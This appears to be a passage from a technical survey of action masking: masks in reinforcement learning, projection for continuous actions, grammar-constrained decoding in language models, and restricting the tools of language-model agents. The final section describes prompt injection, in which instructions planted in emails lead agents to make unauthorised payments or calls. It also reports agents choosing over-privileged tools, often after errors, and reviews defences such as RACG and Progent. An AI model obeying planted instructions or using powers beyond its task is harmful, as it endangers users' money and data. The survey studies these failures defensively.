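Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on this effect for policies whose logits are linear in a fixed set of features. When the agent first reaches a state where the action works, the action's probability is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the sum of the downward pushes that have carried over to that state. In Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability is at most 0.00016 when K = 5.

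The measured effect was about as large. Without a mask, the probability that the agent would descend when on a staircase began at 1/43, or about 0.023, and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of training. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. A common remedy is to reward the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out, but this slows learning in general. With a mask, the probability of descending stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

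The unmasked agents eventually recovered. With the most capable of three network designs, their final score in Craftax was 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked agents. In a simpler version of the game, they were slightly ahead, at 19.2 to 18.9. So the mask mainly saved training time, as expected if it removes only useless actions. Huang and Ontañón's penalised agents might also have improved if trained for far more than 500,000 steps.

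### When nobody knows the mask in advance

Sometimes working out which actions are allowed takes a lot of computation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who refines a building design step by step. Checking whether one refinement meets the project's constraints may take extensive simulation, so the engineer can't check every possible design beforehand.

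The usual approach is again to penalize forbidden actions, which Reboul and colleagues consider fundamentally flawed for learning. Rewards may be noisy, so the learner has to average them over many attempts. In their setting, however, whether an action is allowed never changes, so one attempt is enough to find out. A learner that combines the two signals may keep repeating an action it could already know is forbidden.

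In Reboul and colleagues' model, an attempt reveals an action's exact score, and the action is valid if the score is positive. The score is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights, so d attempts with sufficiently different features determine the whole mask, meaning which actions are valid. An invalid attempt ends the episode. An episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, so one mistake loses at most H reward. If the agent knows everything about the environment except the mask, a simple algorithm that always assumes the most favourable mask consistent with its observations loses at most H · d in total. They also prove that for some environments every algorithm has an expected loss of at least (H/4) · (d − 1), given at least d − 1 episodes. With H = 20 and d = 101, the upper bound is 2,020 and the lower bound is 500.

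A learner can often do better by choosing where to make its mistakes. Suppose it faces a row of doors, one of which leads to a reward of 20 over the episode. Many of the others end the episode with nothing. The rest open onto a corridor that gives a reward of 18 along the way and lets the learner test the same choices again at the end. The learner can lose 20 by choosing wrongly at the first row, but only 2 at the end of the corridor. The optimistic algorithm never uses the corridor, because it treats any untried door as potentially worth 20. Reboul and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that plans where to explore.

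### Continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor's power can take any value in a range, so there is no list of logits to mask. The designer instead needs a rule that turns the network's output into an allowed action.

The most common rule is projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. In 2018 Gal Dalal and colleagues introduced a version known as a safety layer. It learns a linear approximation of how the action affects a safety cost, and then projects the action using that approximation. With a single linear constraint, g · a ≤ b, the nearest allowed action is

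a′ = a − max(0, (g · a − b) / (g · g)) · g

Suppose a robot has two motors whose combined power must not exceed 4, so that g = (1, 1) and b = 4. If the network proposes (3, 2), the excess is 1, and the rule takes 0.5 from each motor to give (2.5, 1.5). If the network proposes (4, 3), the excess is 3, and the rule takes 1.5 from each motor, which again gives (2.5, 1.5).

The robot behaves identically in the two cases, so it gets the same reward whichever proposal was closer to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this many-to-one effect action aliasing. If the network raises the proposed power for both motors by the same small amount, the executed action stays the same, so that part of the gradient is zero. The learner can still find out whether to shift power from one motor to the other. With a single motor capped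 at 4, proposals of 5 and 9 both become 4, and the whole gradient is zero. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) attributes the problem to computing the update through the projection, and proposes updating the network without doing so.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two places to put the projection. It can be part of the policy, so that the gradient passes through it, or the learner can treat it as part of the environment. In the second case, a second network, called the critic, estimates the value of each proposed action and learns from experience that (3, 2) and (4, 3) have the same value. Under mild assumptions, the optimal value is the same either way, so the choice only affects learning. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy.

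The standard remedy is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions. A proposal of (4, 3) then receives a larger penalty than (3, 2), which pushes the learner back towards the allowed set. With such corrections, projection inside the policy matched or beat the alternative in a range of environments. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another problem, which arises when the critic is trained on executed actions but used to evaluate the policy's proposed ones. The critic then has to rate actions such as (4, 3) that never appeared in its training. Training it on the proposed actions avoids this.

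Elaborate corrections are not always necessary. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, compared algorithms across several robot-control tasks and were surprised by how well a simple baseline worked.

Another rule replaces every forbidden proposal with a fixed fail-safe action, such as standing still. This takes little computation and is very safe where such an action exists, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Aliasing is worse than with projection because all forbidden proposals in a state have the same result.

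### Making every output an allowed action

A designer can avoid corrections by changing what the network's output means. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes several ways to do this. One of them, the "ray mask", shrinks the full range of actions towards the centre of the allowed set. Suppose an action can be anything from −10 to 10 but only values from 0 to 4 are allowed. Above the centre, which is 2, the rule squeezes a distance of 8 into a distance of 2, so an output of 10 becomes 4 and an output of 6 becomes 3. No two outputs lead to the same action, so there is no aliasing. However, the rule also moves outputs that were already allowed. An output of 4, for example, becomes 2.5.

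The "generator mask" represents the allowed set as a stretched and flattened cube, and the network chooses a point in the original cube. The "distributional mask", which is the most similar to an ordinary action mask, cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution outside the allowed set and rescales the rest.

Stolz and colleagues tested these methods with PPO on four tasks, training ten agents for each combination. They compared the methods with PPO alone and with a rule that replaces a forbidden action with a random allowed one. Higher scores are better.

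| Method | Reaching a goal past an obstacle | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

All the restricted agents did better than PPO alone. The masks scored far higher than random replacement on the first and last tasks, but about the same on the drones. The walking robot had a limit on its total power, and an episode ended as soon as the robot exceeded it. More than 92% of possible actions exceeded the limit, which explains why PPO alone scored 1. When the researchers removed the limit, PPO scored slightly higher than the ray mask, but almost all of its actions would have broken the limit. The limit reduced the reward slightly,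 and the mask made it possible to learn under the limit.

The distributional mask took about 170 times the computing time of PPO alone, which was too slow for the walking robot. It also had the same flaw as naive masking, because Stolz and colleagues computed its gradient from the original policy, π. The correct log-probability of an allowed action a is log π(a) − log Z, where Z is the total probability that π gives to the allowed set (0.75 in the example with four logits). Z changes as the policy changes, so leaving it out can point the gradient in the wrong direction.

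Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, estimate Z by fitting simple boxes inside and around the allowed set. They tested this on two goal-reaching tasks and a drone. Agents that ignored Z failed to learn either goal-reaching task, while the best corrected agent achieved high returns on the simpler one. Results on the drone were more mixed, and in one comparison the uncorrected agent did slightly better than the agents that used the approximations.

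The ray and generator masks need a convex allowed set, in which a straight line between any two allowed actions stays inside the set. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not go straight ahead, the allowed set has two separate pieces, so it is not convex. Stolz and colleagues extend their estimate of Z to such sets by using several boxes, but leave tests of this in training to future work. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) handle such cases by training two networks in turn. The first learns to turn arbitrary inputs into allowed actions, spread evenly over all those a feasibility model accepts. The second learns which inputs to feed to the first. Two actions on opposite sides of the obstacle can come from neighbouring inputs, so the second network can switch sides by changing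 its output slightly.

The researchers trained three agents per method on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target pose among obstacles. Replacing forbidden actions with "no movement" prevented all violations, but the agent at first learned almost nothing because the rule overrode most of its proposals. Drawing new proposals until one was allowed worked well early on but later became unstable. Projection and action mapping both learned much faster than PPO alone, and action mapping finished slightly ahead with fewer violations. The first network in action mapping is learned, so it occasionally produces a forbidden action. Adding the "no movement" rule as a backup removed these violations and gave the best performance.

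Action mapping outperformed projection more clearly on a second task, steering an aircraft that cannot stop, where the feasibility model was only approximate. Projection puts corrected actions on the edge of the allowed set, where a small error in the model can make them unsafe. Action mapping was also faster than projection. On the robot arm, choosing an action took 1.5 milliseconds with action mapping, 6.7 with projection and 0.9 with PPO alone.

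### Where masks fail

A mask does damage if it removes an action that the agent needs. Two studies examine masks in car factories, where cars wait in several lanes before painting and the factory wants to avoid changing colours. *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025) includes a proof that retrieving a car of the current colour, whenever one is available, is always an optimal choice, so a mask can enforce this rule without lowering the optimal value. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) considers a mask for a similar rule about where to store cars. That rule is a reasonable heuristic, but there is no proof that it is optimal, so the mask may hide the best action in some states.

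Training will not reveal such a mistake, because the agent never takes the hidden action and so collects no evidence of its value. The agent's score may still look good. To check for a mistake, the designer can train some agents without the doubtful part of the mask and compare the results. With good estimates of the unrestricted action values, the designer can also calculate an upper bound on the loss.

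A policy may also come to depend on its mask. A simulator can usually list the valid actions at every step, but a physical robot may have no such list. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, scores in MicroRTS fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents issued about 150 commands per game to squares without a usable unit. They still did much better on the larger maps than the penalised agents.

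Zabounidis and colleagues found a more severe collapse in Craftax, where the performance of their best agent trained only with a mask fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when the mask was removed. Because the mask had always blocked invalid actions, the network had never needed to tell a staircase from a corridor when choosing whether to descend. Its internal representations of states where an action was valid and those where it was invalid were correlated at about 0.8 or higher.

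Their solution is to keep the mask during training but also train the network to predict it, so that the predictions can replace the mask at deployment. The training gives extra weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour most, so a mistake about the staircase counts for more than one about an action the agent would ignore anyway. This agent scored 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 with predicted masks, a drop of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2%, but that figure compares the 43.2 with the 43.9 scored by an agent trained without any mask.

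## Restricting what a language model can write

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In MDP terms, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The policy gives a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary. When another program has to read the output, developers usually want it in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores data in labelled fields. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid in a format. It restricts the actions in each state to the tokens that can still lead to a valid text.

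Constrained decoding applies an action mask to this set each time the model writes a token. Suppose a model has to answer 6 × 7 and the grammar permits only two-digit numbers. For the first token, the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "4", 0.25 to "5" and 0.25 to "The".

1. The mask sets the probability of "The" to zero.
2. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.75. The program divides each of them by 0.75, so "4" rises to 2/3 and "5" to 1/3.
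3. The program draws a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the text and works out which tokens the grammar allows next.

If the program draws "4", the model might give "2" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.2 and a full stop a probability of 0.2. The mask removes the full stop because the number still needs a second digit, and the probability of "2" rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid text, but not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose that after "5" the model would write a second digit with probability only 0.4. Without a mask, it writes 42 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and some valid number with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. Generating many unmasked answers and discarding the invalid ones would therefore give 42 in 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases. With the mask, the model writes 42 in only 2/3 × 3/4 = 50% of cases,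 because the mask ignores the model's low chance of completing a valid number after "5". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes several methods that try to remove this distortion. They are all approximate, since sampling from the exact distribution would take too much computation.

### When the grammar leaves no room for reasoning

Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. A grammar that permits only a final answer rules these steps out. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a grammar limits which problems a model can solve, however good its training.

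The proof relies on a language model having a fixed number of layers. The model makes one pass through them to produce each new token, and a longer prompt gives each layer more to process without adding layers. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a circuit from the class TC0 can compute one such pass, as long as the precision of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

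TC0 circuits consist of threshold gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow polynomially, but the depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same. A TC0 circuit can therefore perform many operations in parallel, enough to multiply two long numbers, but only a fixed number in sequence.

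Banerjee and colleagues extend the result from one token to a whole answer.

1. If a grammar has finitely many valid answers, one of them is the longest. Let its length be N tokens.
2. A circuit of some fixed depth C computes each token. Masking only multiplies the probabilities by zeros and ones, so the depth stays fixed.
3. Stacking the circuits for all N tokens gives a depth of at most N × C. This number does not depend on the length of the prompt, so the whole computation is still in TC0.

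Their example is graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a driver can get from s to t on a map of one-way streets. The answer is yes or no, so the grammar permits a single token. The obvious method marks every junction one street away from s, then every junction two streets away, and so on. Each round depends on the one before, and a larger map can need more rounds.

Graph connectivity is a complete problem for NL, the class of problems solvable by computers that can guess and have very little memory. If a TC0 circuit could solve it, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NL. So unless TC0 and NL are the same class, no model with a fixed number of layers can solve graph connectivity when it may write only "yes" or "no". Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The result rules out only a model that is correct for graphs of every size,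 so a model may still give correct one-word answers for small graphs.

A model regains this ability when the grammar permits reasoning before the answer. For any Turing machine (a simple formal model of a computer) that solves a problem in a polynomial number of steps, Banerjee and colleagues construct a language model that writes one token to record each step, then writes the answer. The new grammar permits any sequence of these records followed by a valid answer, so the mask never blocks a token the model would write. This proves that a suitable model exists, but a trained model may still fail to find the right steps.

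The negative result covers only grammars with finitely many valid outputs. A JSON format with a free-text field for reasoning has infinitely many, so the proof does not apply to it.

In practice, a developer can let the model reason freely and mask only the answer. CRANE, the method that Banerjee and colleagues propose, switches the mask on when the model writes "<<" and off again after ">>". They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems with variables in place of numbers, where the answer is a formula. Averaging their results over nine models gives these percentages of correct formulas:

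| | Formula only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 27.0 | 31.6 |
| Mask on the formula | 28.3 | 36.7 |

The mask did not lower average accuracy in either column. Models that wrote only a formula did worse with or without a mask, which suggests that the missing steps were the cause. The largest gain over unmasked reasoning was 10 points, from 21% to 31%. Some of the improvement came from fixing syntax. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, the share of well-formed formulas rose from 82% to 94%, and accuracy from 29% to 38%.

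FOLIO is a benchmark in which models translate English into formal logic. The grammar used for it allows comments, so a model can reason in them even when the mask applies from the first token. All three models that Banerjee and colleagues tested scored higher this way than with unmasked reasoning, by 0.5 to 9.4 points. CRANE added another 3 to 7 points.

### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking does no harm if the prompt, the required output format and the model's reasoning are the same with and without the mask, and the grammar permits the right answer.

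Let P be the probability that the unmasked model writes the right answer, given the prompt and the reasoning.

1. P is the product of the probabilities of the right answer's tokens, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T, each given the tokens before it.
2. Let Z_t be the total probability of all tokens that the grammar allows at step t, when everything written so far matches the right answer.
3. The right token is always allowed, so rescaling changes its probability from p_t to p_t/Z_t.
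4. The masked probability of the right answer is therefore P/(Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T), or P/∏Z for short.
5. No Z_t is greater than 1, so the masked probability is at least P.

In the example of 6 × 7, P is 0.3 and ∏Z is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the mask raises the probability of 42 to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The probability stays the same only if the mask removes no token that the model might have written on the way to the right answer. The result also holds if the program always takes the most probable token, because if the unmasked model would have written the right answer, all of that answer's tokens are allowed and remain the most probable after masking.

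The conditions can fail in ordinary use. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the prompt for classifying film reviews specified the labels "Positive" and "Negative", but the mask banned both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though the alternatives counted as correct. A less obvious failure occurs when models wrap their JSON in code-block markers that the developer's software accepts but the grammar does not. The mask then removes answers that would have counted as correct.

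Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved the tasks, and the largest only extracted answers. The researchers gave each model the same prompts with and without a mask, and distinguished three kinds of constraint. A format constraint enforces the JSON structure but permits any answer. A validity constraint also uses what the developer knows about the answer, such as its length. A reasoning constraint controls how the model reasons.

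One task was to join the last letters of four names. The models reasoned freely and then gave the answer in JSON. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the ten models.

| Model | No mask | Format only | Format and exactly four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

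Llama3-8B gained 17.4 points, the largest rise that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to a validity constraint. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". With the four-letter rule, it wrote "oyaa". The format constraint alone changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models, because they already followed the format well. So most of the benefit came from extra information about the answer, which a developer may not have for other tasks.

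Some of the other gains come mostly from better formatting. Nguyen and colleagues required Gemma2-9B to put both its reasoning and its answer in JSON, and counted outputs in any other format as wrong. Without the mask, only 0.2% of its outputs were in the required format. The mask raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0% to 86.7%.

The proof assumes that the model's reasoning stays fixed, so it gives no guarantee for constraints that change the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On problems from AIME 2026, a hard mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered that of Qwen3.5-4B from 62.2% to 55.6%. Both changes are uncertain, since scores varied by several points from run to run. But a forced opening can steer a model away from a method that would have worked.

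### How the two results fit together

Nguyen and colleagues hold the reasoning fixed and study how a mask affects the answer that follows, while Banerjee and colleagues study what happens when the grammar removes the reasoning. On a large street map, a model that answers immediately does poorly because it has not traced the streets, and a mask that permits only "yes" or "no" does not make its answer any worse. In MDP terms, the reasoning tokens earn no reward themselves, but without them the model cannot reach the states in which it would answer well.

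If this account is right, accuracy should fall sharply when a format removes the intermediate steps. Experiments with commercial models support this. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format restrictions reduced reasoning ability, and it prompted much of the later work. In the last-letter task, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the explanation came too late to help the model reach its answer.

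Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a larger effect with GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. The model solved 60% of them when it reasoned in ordinary text, but 10% when a setting forced it to reply by filling in a function's inputs, which it did without writing any reasoning first. When the function was optional, the model hardly ever used it and solved 57%.

Restricting only the answer can help. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode often matched or improved accuracy in classification tasks, such as choosing among 49 diseases. They suggest that JSON mode reduced errors by narrowing the possible answers, as a validity constraint does.

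### Losses that begin with the prompt

Accuracy can also fall when the format leaves room for reasoning and no mask is used. In tests by Tam and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 74.7% of GSM8K problems when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 49.3% when the prompt specified the fields.

Lee and colleagues measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately. They tested all 72 combinations of six open models, three reasoning benchmarks and four formats. For each combination, they compared free-form answers with answers to a prompt that requested the format, then added a mask without changing the prompt. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone.

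The further loss of 1.6 points does not contradict the no-harm proof, because the mask also covered the reasoning. In the XML format, for example, the grammar banned < and > from the reasoning text, so a model could not write inequalities in the usual way.

A model may also leave out reasoning that the grammar permits. With an XML mask, the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano on competition mathematics problems fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The same prompt without the mask lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points. Under the mask, the model wrote much shorter responses and often put a remark about how to solve the problem in place of the answer. The older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training in structured output focused on JSON and did not carry over to other formats. A developer who adds a mask should therefore check what the model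 writes in the reasoning field, even when the output is valid.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when prompted to use a particular format, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about a point on average. But Fan found that the same model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it was prompted to answer in JSON. Lee and colleagues asked for only two fields, reasoning and answer, while Fan asked for a description of the problem, the known values, an approach and a check of every step. When Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, the model scored 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the fall. Much of the rest occurred because responses reached a length limit before they were finished.

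Running out of space does not explain every case. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in the same test, and the loss remained when Fan gave it four times as much space. Fan proposes that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, and that a model loses accuracy only if it has none to spare. This fits the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 89% with or without JSON. However, Haiku scored almost as well as Sonnet in ordinary text but lost much more accuracy with JSON, so a model's accuracy in ordinary text does not show how much spare capacity it has. The explanation is hard to test unless researchers can measure spare capacity another way.

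Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovers most of the loss. Fan asked models to solve the problem in ordinary text and then rewrite the solution in JSON, which recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues used a second request to convert the finished answer into the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of their 72 combinations and significantly reduced it in 2, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. A program can avoid most of the extra tokens by using a single response and switching on the mask once the reasoning is complete. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

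## Restricting the tools of a language-model agent

A language model on its own only writes text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions in other software that do things like search a mailbox or transfer money. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. A program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. In MDP terms, each complete call is an action, so the tool list determines what the agent can do beyond writing text. Constrained decoding can guarantee that a call is well formed, but the call can still send money to the wrong person.

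The usual rule for deciding which tools to give an agent comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the rights needed for its job. Following it limits the damage from ordinary mistakes and from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. For example, planted instructions cannot get an agent to send money if it has no way to make payments.

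The developer of a phone app can decide its permissions in advance because the app always does the same few jobs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent's job changes with every request. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a website for managing code. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment.

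A list of tool names is often too coarse to express such limits. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The agent has to change the amount of scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. Redirecting payment 6 to a stranger would use the same tool with different arguments, so a rule based on tool names has to allow both calls or neither.

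### Removing a tool, checking it or advising against it

A designer who doesn't want an agent to send emails can leave the email tool off the agent's list of tools. The agent then plans without it from the start, but it also loses every legitimate use of the tool. Alternatively, the designer can keep the tool and have a separate program check each call, allowing some emails and refusing others. A refused call uses up a step, though the error message may help the agent find a permitted alternative.

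The designer can also leave the tool available and use instructions or training to discourage the model from using it. This changes the policy but removes nothing from the action set. As Christodorescu and colleagues note, training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs the model receives. If a model complies with 1% of attempts to misuse a tool, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed.

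Leaving a tool off the list prevents its use only if the software also refuses calls to unlisted tools, because a model can output any tool name. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B called nonexistent tools in 96 of 544 scenarios.

### Showing a tool only when it is authorised

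A tool list can also change during a task. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), which works out a new list at every step. It relies on a description of each tool that records which facts the tool needs before it can run, which facts it establishes, and whether its risk is low, medium or high. Risky tools also need an authorisation, which is a further fact that a trusted source must establish first. At each step, the program does the following:

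1. It searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the present facts to the goal. Each tool costs 1, plus a penalty of λ if its risk is medium or 4λ if its risk is high.
2. It selects the tools in that sequence that could run now.
3. It hides any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorisation is missing.
4. If this leaves nothing, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can establish the missing authorisation. If no such tool exists, it shows no risky tool and asks for the user's help.

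Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent has to search for the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. Sending is high-risk and is authorised only once the recipient is confirmed. The step that reads the email confirms the recipient from verified data about the message, not from the text that Dana or anyone else wrote. The sending tool becomes available only after that, when the draft is ready. If the user had asked for a summary, the sending tool would never have become available.

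The penalty λ determines how long a detour the method will take to avoid a risky tool. One step with a high-risk tool counts as 1 + 4λ, and six low-risk steps count as 6. The method picks the route with the lower total, so it takes the longer route if λ is above 1.25.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools. Their agent was a simple program that represented the worst case by obeying any planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool. Over-blocking is the share of tasks requiring authorisation that failed because the method never showed the agent a tool it needed.

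| Tools the agent can see | Tasks completed | Over-blocking | Planted instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Next tool on the shortest route, whatever its risk | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| RACG with λ = 0.5 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| RACG with λ = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With λ = 0.5, the method sometimes chose a shortcut that relied on a risky tool and then had to hide that tool, which left the agent stuck. When seven language models replaced the simple program, they completed every task that required authorisation, and RACG again blocked all the planted calls.

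These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they are weak evidence about how much it limits what the agent can achieve. An agent with all 100 tools completed every task too, so the tasks were probably too easy to show much loss from restricting the tools. The 25% figure also comes from the test design, since 20 of the 80 tasks with planted instructions contained a risky shortcut.

The guarantee holds only if the facts that authorise a tool can come only from trusted sources, such as the user or a system check. When Iyer and Babu let outside content establish these facts, planted instructions succeeded in 25% of trials, as often as without the gate. RACG also does not check a tool's arguments once the tool is authorised, so an agent allowed to send a reply could still send it to the wrong address.

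### Checking the arguments of each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; updated May 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Its policy is a list of rules, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first version of the policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any external data.

Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the language model proposes new rules for reading emails and posting messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the language model proposes allowing messages only to that name.

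Before Progent changes its policy, a logic solver checks whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one did not. If it wouldn't, the change takes effect immediately. If it would, someone has to approve the change, unless the user has configured Progent to approve or deny such changes automatically. Without approval, the set of permitted calls cannot grow, even if the language model proposes a bad rule.

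Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Progent reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers had it approve every policy change. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

Sharma and colleagues measured how many fewer tasks an agent completed with each of five systems in place. They ran AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with and without each system, and planted no instructions in either run. In the results below, the model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or judged the calls.

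| System | How it limits calls | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Rules on tools and arguments that change during the task | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | A model judges each call | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Permission Assistant | A model predicts whether the user would permit each call | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Checks on where the data in each call came from | 86.6% | 64.9% |
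| AC4A | Permissions that a model writes once per task | 85.6% | 50.5% |

The five systems did not all use the same agent, so the drop within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows. Progent's drop in completion also depended on which model wrote its rules. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, completion fell by 5.2 points.

Restrictions can make an agent fail many tasks because a single refused call may end a task. If a policy allows each necessary call with an independent probability of 0.9, it allows every call in a five-call task only 59% of the time. Progent allowed about 90% of the calls in AgentDojo's own solutions, compared with 72% for AC4A. Progent's agents still completed as many tasks as before, perhaps because they found other permitted calls that did the same job.

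Cruder restrictions tend to interfere more with an agent's work. Shi and colleagues report that removing whole tools before a task began lowered task success more than Progent did and stopped fewer attacks. In a small experiment in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), agents chose unnecessarily powerful tools in 40% of runs. Shortening the tool list ended this but reduced task success by 10%.

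### When a weaker tool would be enough

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents choose when several permitted tools can do the same job. They wrote 544 simulated scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three that had more power than the task required. Any of the six could complete the task alone. For example, an agent that had to change an employee's manager could use the personnel system or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call succeeded. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

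The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, but above 30% for six of the eleven models and 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Models often switched to a powerful tool after an error. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered a measure of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues had more success with training that targeted these choices directly, which lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

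*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found high rates of over-privileged tool selection, even in stronger models. The study gave ten models written guidance for a type of task and asked them to select tools from a full inventory, without showing how much power each tool had. The broader tools often needed fewer inputs, which made them convenient. The models made over-privileged selections for between 44% and 61% of requests, but this count includes any tool outside the reference answer, even a weak one, so it overstates how often they chose excessive power.

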